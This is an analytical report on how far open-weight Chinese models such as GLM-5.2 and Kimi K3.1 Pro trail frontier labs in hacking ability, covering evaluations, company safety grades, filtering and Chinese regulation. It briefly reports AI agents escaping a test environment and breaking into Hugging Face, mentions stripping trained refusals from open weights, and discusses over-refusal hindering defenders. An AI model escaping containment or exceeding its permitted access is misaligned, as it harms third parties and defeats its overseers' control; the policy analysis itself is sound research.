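CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from the downloaded weights, without any filters Zhipu may use on its own service. It tested the Anthropic and OpenAI models as the public gets them, with their filters on. This makes the comparison unfair to Zhipu as a measure of how hard the companies try. If anything, though, the test understates what an attacker can get from GLM-5.2, because CAISI left in place the model's trained refusals, which an attacker could remove.

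The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks. The Next Web, which takes the result from a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark with it. The GLM-5.2 result seems to contradict CAISI's finding that the model refused most malicious requests. The most likely explanation is that SaferAI's tasks, like those from ExploitBench, did not state a criminal purpose.

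Refusing that much can hinder defenders, who may need the same help. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, and hospitals can't adapt that quickly. Hugging Face has many engineers who can put a new model to work within hours, so its experience is probably a poor guide to how hospitals would fare.

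Moonshot's models have shown no more restraint on technical tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or attack a simulated network. When AISI later tested K3.1 Pro on three new cyber ranges, it also refused nothing. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI ran K3.1 Pro as released, while the safeguards on Mythos 5, the comparison model, were switched off. Any Moonshot customer could therefore have asked K3.1 Pro for the same attacks.

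### What the companies test and promise

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of company practices. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts, including the head of a Beijing safety institute, then graded the companies from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). The table gives the overall results and the grades in three of the six areas.

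| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D- |
| Zhipu | D- (0.88) | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

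Risk assessment matters most for open weights. It covers a company's own tests for dangerous capabilities and the access it gives outside testers before release, so it reflects how much the company knows about a model while it can still withhold it. All three Chinese companies fail on risk assessment, and none has published a safety framework. The reviewers describe leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity".

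Zhipu and Alibaba do better on current harms, where they outscore both Meta and xAI. This area includes privacy and watermarking AI-generated material. Chinese regulation has probably helped, because China has required companies to label such material since 2025.

A company's home country is a poor guide to its grade. Mistral is last even though the European Union has some of the strictest AI legislation, and xAI scores below Zhipu and Alibaba. The leading labs are well ahead of everyone else, but their best overall grade is a C+. The institute also criticises Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold.

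The index leaves out Moonshot, which is a serious gap for this comparison. Its evidence also ends before the release of GLM-5.2, and its overall grade mixes misuse with matters such as whistleblower protection. A newer tracker scores the models' behaviour instead of the companies' policies. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that leading models differ widely in how safely they act as autonomous agents, and that open-weight models did worst.

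Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, which required it to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. The index found that it still had none in mid-2026. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a domestic set of commitments through an industry alliance. They promised to maintain safety teams and to test their models by attacking them, but outsiders have few ways to check whether they do.

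The most detailed Chinese framework comes from the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published it in 2025 with the consultancy Concordia AI. The framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can release green models with routine monitoring, but must strengthen the safeguards on yellow ones and suspend work on red ones until they have reduced the risk. When the laboratory tested frontier models that year, none reached even the yellow zone for hacking. Models have become much better at hacking since then, and the framework does not bind the companies that now build China's best models.

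### A two-week delay and a data filter

Two followers did take precautions against hacking in the second half of 2026. On August 14 Zhipu announced that it would withhold GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During that time it planned to test its controls with vetted security partners and strengthen them.

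Zhipu caused some of the danger itself. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that the company deliberately added training tasks that rewarded the model for finding flaws. The model also became much better at exploiting them, which Zhipu had not intended, and more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench.

The delay applied only to the full model's weights. Subscribers could use GLM-5.3 from launch day for as little as $18 a month, with whatever monitoring Zhipu had in place, and Zhipu published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, during the delay. Two weeks is long enough for a security partner to scan some of its own software and fix what it finds, but much too short for most of that software's users to install the fixes. There is also no public sign that the review made the model less capable. Anthropic was describing it as Mythos-class by late September,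 although Anthropic is a competitor with reason to stress the danger.

Zhipu's licence also requires very large companies to pass a Zhipu security review before they use GLM-5.3 commercially, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, though it exempts products that only build the model into particular features. This requirement may influence a cloud company, but criminals will ignore it.

Moonshot tried to change the model itself. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training, the stage after basic training in which a developer improves a model at particular tasks. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed hacking ability rising steadily as this training grew. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in an earlier training stage and to security tasks in post-training. It removed both before the open release and kept the general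 coding tasks.

The company measured the filter's effect with its own unpublished test, based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing with the program's usual protections switched on. A version trained without the filter solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81.0% for the released version.

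Such with-and-without comparisons are rare, and Moonshot deserves credit for publishing one that makes its own filter look modest. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the original K3 scored 33.3% on the same test. Post-training without the filter therefore added 57.2 percentage points, and the filter removed 9.5 of them, or about a sixth. The released model fails twice as often as the unfiltered one (19% against 9.5%), but it still solves about four tasks in five.

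Filtering probably achieves so little here because writing an exploit is largely programming. A model that can analyze how a complicated program manages its memory already has much of the skill needed to break that program. Removing the ability that remains after filtering would mean removing coding skill, which Moonshot's customers pay for.

The released model performed comparably to Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges, which suggests that it still has substantial offensive capability after filtering. AISI did not compare it with the unfiltered version, so the tests don't show how much capability the filter removed.

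Moonshot's stated aim was to keep open weights from advancing the frontier of hacking ability; it had not promised to make the model harmless. It says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. By Moonshot's own figures, the filter also kept the model below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, an open rival already available, which scored 85.7%. Without the filter, K3.1 Pro would have scored about five points higher than V4.1-Flash.

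Moonshot's rule would be weak as a general rule for developers, though. The limit rises whenever a leading lab releases a better model, regardless of that model's safeguards. If Anthropic offers a powerful model behind filters and account checks, the rule would allow an equally capable model without them three months later. The rule also would not slow followers who are already more than three months behind, as AISI's estimates suggest they are.

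### What Chinese regulation covers

China regulates chatbots more closely than the United States does. Under national rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. A 2024 technical standard requires the company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

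Most of this concerns what the model's answers might contain. The standard lists 31 risks, ranging from subversion and separatism to discrimination, trade secrets and privacy. It also includes a general instruction for companies to pay attention to the use of AI for writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons, but no test for it. Graham Webster, a China specialist at Stanford, likewise says in The Next Web's report that the rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse.

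Later guidance addresses misuse somewhat more directly. A national standards committee revised its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025, and the new version discusses weapons, loss of human control and the danger that criminals will adapt open-source models. But the framework is advisory and sets no level of hacking ability at which a company must stop a release.

The common view that China regulates its developers heavily on content and lightly on misuse is therefore mostly right. The important exception is that the 2023 rules require a provider that discovers a user doing something illegal to restrict or close the account, keep records and inform the authorities. American law puts no such general duty on AI companies, which police their accounts largely by choice. On paper, a criminal using Zhipu's own service in China faces stricter supervision than one using an American chatbot.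 But the duty applies only to service providers, so a criminal who runs the published weights privately avoids it.

China is also stricter about the security flaws a model might find. Since 2021 a company that learns of a flaw in its own product has had to report it to the industry ministry within two days, and people who discover flaws may not share undisclosed ones with foreigners other than the product's maker. These rules limit what a Chinese security researcher may do with flaws found with GLM-5.3. They also give the state early knowledge of flaws it could use for attack, and they do not stop a foreign attacker who has downloaded the model.

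The US government, by contrast, leaves content largely alone, but in June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models on national security grounds. There is no publicly known case of the Chinese government forcing a developer to withdraw a model over hacking. The White House's voluntary framework provides for reviewing certain closed frontier models for hacking risk, but it reportedly does not yet cover open-source models, according to The Next Web. So neither government had a working check on the hacking ability of open-weight models when GLM-5.2 and K3 came out.

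### Whether Beijing will limit open weights

ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a newsletter article from July 2026, cites Reuters reports that Chinese regulators were discussing whether to bar future powerful models from public release or restrict them to domestic use. In a speech in Shanghai that month, Xi Jinping praised openness but also called for early-warning systems and for AI to remain under human control. Mark Witzke, a researcher on US-China technology policy, told Shen (2026) that China might make the same calculation as the United States and decide that powerful models are too dangerous to release, especially in open form.

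Beijing has good reasons to restrict the release of open models. ChinaTalk points out that the benefits of giving models away, such as goodwill abroad, are spread thinly, while the harm falls on a security apparatus that does not want to share its hacking advantage with separatists and dissidents. Chinese state-owned companies are also notoriously bad at security and could be among the first victims. The founders' commitment to open source and the appeal of having the world build on Chinese technology weigh against restrictions. Officials also depend on technical advice from experts, nearly all of whom have a stake in the industry.

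The four writers gave odds on how China would handle its first Mythos-level model. Three gave 45% to 65% to a staged release, with ministries and trusted companies getting access first, and 20% to 45% to a release with minimal intervention. Each of the three rated the staged release most likely or tied for most likely. The fourth gave the highest odds, 45%, to the state keeping the model to itself. What followed looks most like minimal intervention. Zhipu published GLM-5.3 after a short delay that the company itself had announced, Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, and no regulator is known to have stopped either release. That doesn't rule out private conversations, which the writers say are routine, or a better model that nobody outside the government has heard of.

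On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

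The draft is lenient towards open source. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers, and it offers simplified licensing for other open-source exports. The exemption makes sense for models like GLM-5.3, since a licence cannot recall weights already copied around the world. The effect on the window depends on whether a developer would need permission before first publishing a model, and on how readily officials would refuse. The simplified licence could be a real check or a formality. In the meantime, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), also from ChinaTalk. Moonshot still released K3.1 Pro's weights in November, within weeks of the announcement.

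If Beijing did use licences to hold back dangerous weights, the public would wait longer for access to them, but the Chinese state would not. The licence application might even let Chinese officials examine a model earlier.

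## How far behind the followers are

Evaluators estimate a developer's lag indirectly, by scoring models on tasks and converting the difference in scores into months. Different conversion methods can give quite different answers for the same pair of models. Results from the first half of 2026 imply a lag of two to eight months for the best Chinese or open-weight models, and differences in method account for a good part of that range.

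### Turning scores into months

Matching is the most direct way to convert a gap in scores into a lag in time. The evaluator finds the last date on which the best model in the world was no better than the follower's model, and counts the months from then to the follower's release. If a model released in June beats everything that existed in January but loses to a frontier model from February, the frontier passed its level in February and the lag is four months. An evaluator can also fit a straight line through the scores of successive frontier models and find when the line reached the follower's score. A rougher method is to divide the gap in points by the number of points the frontier gains in a year.

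These answers can differ by months, as Epoch AI's Capabilities Index shows. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale of general ability, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by an average of 8 points. By matching, it put the lag at four months. In a later analysis, it calculated that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. At that pace, 8 points is about seven months. Epoch AI also compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

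Much of the difference comes from how Epoch decides that an open model has caught up. Because every score is an estimate, Epoch recalculates the whole index many times, each time from a random redraw of the benchmark results. It counts an open model as level with an older frontier model if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead requires the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag grows from four months to six. The lenient 5% rule also means that noisier scores produce shorter lags, because they make it harder to show that the older frontier model is better.

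The table shows the lags of four Chinese models under stricter matching and both trend calculations, using Epoch's scores as of September 1, 2026. Lags are in months from each model's release.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Score | Matching | Fitted line | Gap ÷ 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | April 20 | 151.0 | 5.0 | 7.6 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 24 | 149.2 | 8.5 | 9.2 | 10.7 |
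| GLM-5.2 | June 16 | 152.0 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 9.0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 16 | 157.3 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 4.4 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro has the longest lag in the last column partly because that column compares each follower with the newest frontier model, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Pro the day before V4 Pro came out. Matching has a different weakness. Because the frontier moves in steps, a small difference in score can produce a large difference in lag. K2.6 scored less than two points above V4 Pro, well within the error of either score, but its lag is three and a half months shorter. The frontier barely moved between August and November 2025, so those two points were enough to match K2.6 to a frontier model released several months later.

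Matching scores on release day also gives the shortest lag for anything a new model can do. K3 scored 157 points, up from about 151 for Moonshot's earlier models. Its lag on release day was four months, but leading labs had passed 153 points in November 2025, so an ability that appears at 153 took eight months to reach Moonshot's users.

### Eight months or two for DeepSeek V4

In May 2026 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that put it about eight months behind the frontier. The method comes from exam design, where testers want to estimate how able the students are and how hard the questions are at the same time. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

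*p* = σ(θ − δ), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ).

A model whose ability, θ, equals a task's difficulty, δ, solves it half the time. The odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), are *e* raised to the power θ − δ. Dividing one model's odds by another's cancels out the difficulty, so the better model's odds are higher by the same factor on every task.

CAISI estimated these abilities for 35 models from 16 benchmarks, using a scale where 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times V4's. GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time, and 58% of the time on one that V4 solves 10% of the time.

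CAISI converted the gap from points to months by comparing trend lines for American and Chinese models. It also found that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was roughly eight months old. But DeepSeek's technical report implied a lag of only about two months, because V4 looked about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the benchmarks the company had chosen.

Both results can be genuine. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests and came within a point of it on a set of graduate-level science questions, but all of these scores were 90% or higher, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher. V4 fell behind on tests where both models scored lower. It scored 44% against 60% for Opus 4.6 at rewriting software tools in another programming language, and 46% against 63% on abstract puzzles. On a set of 285 difficult hacking exercises, CAISI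 estimated from a sample that V4 would solve 32%, compared with 46% for Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5.

CAISI used its own unpublished programming test, so no developer could have trained a model on it, and CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing the results. This makes a lag of eight months more believable than a lag of two. CAISI is not neutral, but matching on Epoch's scores also puts V4 eight and a half months behind.

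There is more reason to doubt that V4 was the right model to test. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scores slightly higher on Epoch's index. The public's window depends on how far behind the best follower is at each task.

The method also treats a model's ability as a single number. CAISI gave its five fields equal weight, so hacking made up only a fifth of the result. A developer whose models are unusually good or bad at hacking would look average overall.

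### Averages over several years

Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. For each day, Epoch took the best Chinese model and counted the time since the leading American model was last no more than one index point better. The lag was longest at the start, when Chinese developers did not pass GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after its release. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April. On Epoch's later scores, Moonshot's K2.5 passed it in January 2026, nine months after o3's release.

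Over nearly the same years, Epoch estimated that open-weight models from all countries lagged by an average of only three months. Part of that difference is real, since Meta's Llama models were among the best open ones for part of that period. The rest probably comes from different rules for deciding when a model has caught up.

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a much smaller gap, with the best American model just 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. It compares ratings from Arena, a website where people vote between two models' anonymous answers. With ratings near 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, enough to win around 56% of the votes between the two models. The percentage itself means very little because the ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing the predicted votes. People also vote on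 ordinary conversations, where last year's model may answer just as well. The figure is a fair sign that Chinese chatbots please their users, but it is almost no evidence of how useful they are for hacking.

### Four to seven months in hacking

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, gives the most useful estimate for hacking. It put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the closed frontier, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. CAISI's results fit the earlier range of six to ten months. Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scored below Anthropic's Opus 4 on two hacking benchmarks, though Opus 4 was by then more than five months old.

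The first of AISI's two kinds of test was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each of which needs a particular skill, such as exploiting a website or working out what a compiled program does. Eight of the tasks would normally require an expert with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was released 4.3 months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

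The other test was the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that Mythos Preview had been the first to finish. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6's progress up to step 11 and then stalled. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been at the frontier even when it was released.

"Four to seven months" therefore describes GLM-5.2's lag on two kinds of task, not a margin of error. V4 Pro's lag on the network was longer than seven months. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has few test networks of this kind. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. If the model loses track, an attacker could help by taking over at the difficult point.

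The open models cost much less to run. At the developers' list prices, an attempt on the network using 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. AISI gave every model the same number of tokens. If it had given each the same amount of money, V4 Pro could have made about 70 attempts for every one by Opus 4.5. The extra attempts would help most on tasks that V4 Pro sometimes solves, and hardly at all on those where it gets stuck at the same step every time.

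AISI adds that it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Such effort, called elicitation, includes writing better instructions, supplying better tools and training the model further. Attackers can do all of this with open weights, for as long as they like. An evaluator who tests a model in its first week may therefore record a longer lag than defenders will get.

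### Why Kimi K3 looked far behind

Kimi K3 came out on July 16, and a week later UK AISI and CAISI reported that it performed "significantly below" the newest frontier models at hacking. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3's overall score on ExploitBench was 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. GLM-5.2 had scored 24%. K3's score came from partial progress. It did not get as far as running an attacker's own code for any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models did so for 20 on average. On the 32-step network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the leaders step 28.5.

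The two agencies did not convert these results into a lag in months, but the gap looks much smaller when K3 is matched with earlier models that had similar results. Before Mythos Preview, the best average on that network was 16 steps, by Opus 4.6. K3 did slightly better, five months after Opus 4.6 came out. K3 also finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. No model had done so before Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced just over three months earlier. There is less evidence on exploits, but Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's models before Mythos Preview could rarely run their own code either.

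K3 was far behind the leading models in capability, but its lag in time was ordinary. The leading labs had made one of their biggest jumps in hacking ability that spring, and K3 was close to where they had been just before it. The size of a capability gap doesn't show how soon a follower will match the leaders' models.

The average of 17 steps also needs some caution. TechInformed points out that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model at step 17 of 32 has done less than half of the work. A gap of a few steps between two models may also reflect a larger difference near the end than near the start.

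K3's skills were also uneven. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular describes testing a copy on its own servers. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on the company's suite of multi-stage attacks. Closed models began solving its challenges early in 2026, and K3 became the first open-weight model to solve any of them, perhaps half a year or less later. But it solved nothing in a harder suite that requires original research on real software. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why K3 was weaker at exploits than at general tasks.

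Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to the usual benchmarks at the expense of more general ability. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he isn't a disinterested judge, but K3's scores are at least consistent with his suspicion. On Epoch's general index, K3 was four and a half months behind the best model by matching. It scored about 3% below that model, but this percentage is as meaningless as Stanford's. On ExploitBench, K3 scored less than half as high as the leaders.

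### Why K3.1 Pro did not

On December 8, 2026, AISI reported that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, performed comparably to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges. It was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Mythos 5 came out on June 9 and K3.1 Pro in late October, a lag of four and a half months.

The new ranges are more realistic than the old one. Faisal describes the first, Doing Life, as a small company network with up-to-date antivirus on every machine and weaker login methods disabled. The model starts inside the network and must complete 23 steps. In Doing Life Advanced, it starts outside with no password, and its only way in is a website that the designers left vulnerable. The designers planted no route into the third range, Zero Energy, and a security review found no known way to break in.

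| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Finished 3 of 10, average step 20 | Finished 2 of 10, average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Finished 1 of 10 | Finished 0 of 10, best attempt step 21 |
| Zero Energy | Finished 0 of 12 | Finished 0 of 12 |

With so few attempts, "comparably" means that AISI could not tell the models apart. A model that finishes 3 of 10 attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and one that finishes 2 of 10 could have a rate from about 3% to 56%. One model could be twice as reliable as the other without this test showing it. But K3.1 Pro did at least as well on each range, so the results don't suggest that it was the weaker model.

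A successful run with K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, an attacker would spend around $140 for each success on Doing Life and $420 for each success on the advanced version. Few criminals would find that too expensive.

The change from K3 to K3.1 Pro in three months has several causes, the largest of which is probably the choice of comparison model. AISI and CAISI compared K3 with the best American models available that July. AISI compared K3.1 Pro with an Anthropic model from June that was no longer the company's best by December. If AISI had used the best American models again in December, K3.1 Pro would also have looked far behind. K3.1 Pro never broke into Zero Energy, whereas OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models did so in every run they completed.

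The tests also covered different skills. K3 did worst at writing exploits, a skill AISI did not test in K3.1 Pro. A network attack relies more on stringing together known weaknesses and stolen passwords than on writing exploits, which suits a model that is good at long tasks.

K3.1 Pro is also a better model. Maier writes that its extra training included much more reinforcement learning (practising tasks and learning from successes) across hundreds of kinds of task. It scored more than twice as high as K3 on Moonshot's own exploit test, even with the security material filtered out. How much each cause contributed is unclear, because no one has published results for K3 on the new ranges or for K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench.

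### When the clock starts

Mythos 5 and K3.1 Pro launched four and a half months apart, but the window for defenders starts when somebody first demonstrates the capability, and Mythos 5 was not the first model of its kind. According to Epoch, Anthropic described it as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at hacking. If K3.1 Pro is level with Mythos 5, it is probably at least close to Mythos Preview. The table gives the lag in months from three possible starting points to two possible ends: K3.1 Pro's launch on October 24 and the November 4 deadline by which Moonshot had promised to release the weights.

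| Starting point in 2026 | To launch | To open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic starts using Mythos Preview, February 24 | 8.0 | 8.3 |
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, April 7 | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| Anthropic releases Mythos 5, June 9 | 4.5 | 4.9 |

The middle row is probably the most relevant to someone defending a network, because it starts from when the public learned what was coming. It gives about seven months before anyone could download a model with similar ability at attacking networks. The February figure is somewhat too long, since the early version was weaker than the one Anthropic announced. If Anthropic was right that GLM-5.3 had Mythos-class hacking ability, defenders had less than five months, until about the end of August.

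The difference between versions matters for OpenAI's lag too. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 16 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. A week later, AISI found GPT-5.5 nearly as good as Mythos Preview, and better on some hacking exercises, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). But AISI had compared it with the early version of Mythos Preview. The newer version also completed a second range, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). OpenAI therefore either trailed by two weeks or had not yet caught up, depending on which version counts as the frontier.

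Unreleased models distort broader indices in the same way. Epoch's general index includes only models with enough public benchmark results, and its list of successive frontier models goes from GPT-5.4 Pro in March to GPT-5.5 Pro in April, omitting Mythos Preview. Epoch warns that its lags may be too short for this reason, since followers look closer than they are when a leading lab withholds its best model. Followers may also have unreleased models, but a company that usually publishes its best work within weeks is holding back less.

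The measured lag is therefore a better guide to how much time the public has to prepare than to the balance of power between states, which also depends on private models.

### What a jump does to the lag

Sudden jumps at the frontier are hard to account for with a trend line. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the earlier trend in hacking and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. If followers stayed four to seven months behind the old trend, they would need 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview, and would do so between March and June 2027. AISI said in July that its estimate was not a prediction of whether open-weight models would reproduce the spring's jumps.

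K3.1 Pro seems to have matched the frontier's jump in network attacks in under seven months. AISI concluded in December that the followers' lag had broadly held, but that they were reaching a higher level of capability at the end of it. This is one case, and Epoch's seven-month figure came mostly from tests of exploit writing, for which K3.1 Pro has no independent result. Still, it counts against the hope that a large jump at the frontier automatically gives defenders more time.

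By late 2026, the lag appeared to be widening on Zero Energy but narrowing on general benchmarks. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro overtook GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Before October 2025, open-weight models lagged by three months on Epoch's average, and in early 2026 they lagged by four. A change that small could easily come from the timing of model releases.

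The Zero Energy result can't yet show how far behind the followers are. Evaluators can calculate a lag only after a follower has caught up, so averages of completed lags leave out the abilities that take longest to copy. Until an open-weight model breaks into the Zero Energy network, the months since GPT-6 Astra first did so are only a minimum for the lag.

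## How followers catch up

A follower can repeat a leading lab's work with its own researchers and whatever chips it can get. It can also train on the leader's outputs, steal the leader's weights or improve a model it already has. Most followers probably use more than one of these routes, so it is hard to tell how many months each route saves.

### Repeating a result with less computation

A leading lab has to discover whether something is possible through experiments, many of which fail, while followers start out knowing that it works. OpenAI showed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept the training method secret. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which had similar abilities, and published its own method. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training on its outputs, so R1 may not be purely independent research, but in either case secrecy gained OpenAI only about four months.

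Followers also need less computation than the leader did. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the training computation behind a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. They put 179 models on a single scale of ability, using results from 38 benchmarks, and then related each model's score *C* to the number of operations *F* in its training:

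*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*.

Here *k* is how much ability extra computation adds, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. The models within one generation of Meta's Llama share a training recipe but differ in computation, so the researchers used them to estimate *k* at 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better algorithms therefore raises ability as much as multiplying the computation by *e* to the power 0.297/0.168, or about 6.

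That estimate is very uncertain, mostly because of *k*. Llama 2 on its own implies a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. Earlier work on models up to 2023 had put the factor at about 3. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) argues for a much higher factor, between 16 and 60. The paper comes from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. It draws a line through the models that reached each level of ability with the least computation, and it includes gains from post-training.

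In the forum discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a commenter objected that the result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of computation to make up for poor algorithms. It is easy to train far more efficiently than those developers did. But a follower trying to match such a model still needs much less computation than its developer used, and outsiders don't know how efficient the training of Claude Mythos Preview was.

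An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs around 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so an example training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 32,000 chips for three months. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million. The table shows what the same result would cost later, in millions of dollars, if chip prices stayed the same.

| Yearly fall in computation | After 4 months | After 7 months | After 12 months |
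|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 97 | 74 | 47 |
| 6-fold | 77 | 49 | 23 |
| 16-fold | 56 | 28 | 9 |
| 60-fold | 36 | 13 | 2 |

At the sixfold rate, the cost falls to $23 million in a year, or about $16 million if chips also keep getting cheaper at their historical rate. But the best followers have been catching up in four to seven months, when the cost has fallen only to between 55% and 35% of the original. They also have to start training months before release, when the saving is even smaller. So at this rate, a developer that catches up that quickly through better algorithms alone needs a training budget fairly close to the leader's.

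Leading developers use less computing power for training than many outsiders thought. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan also credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in ability. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) reports a clarification that the figure includes post-training, and considers it bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters.

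Another contributor to the thread, however, points out that the Mythos and Fable models, which matter most for hacking, may well have used more compute, and considers 3 × 10²⁶ operations for Fable 5. By the arithmetic above, a run that size would cost about $420 million, or occupy 96,000 H100s for three months. Moonshot raised $3.5 billion in a single funding round, so it could pay for such a run if it could get the chips.

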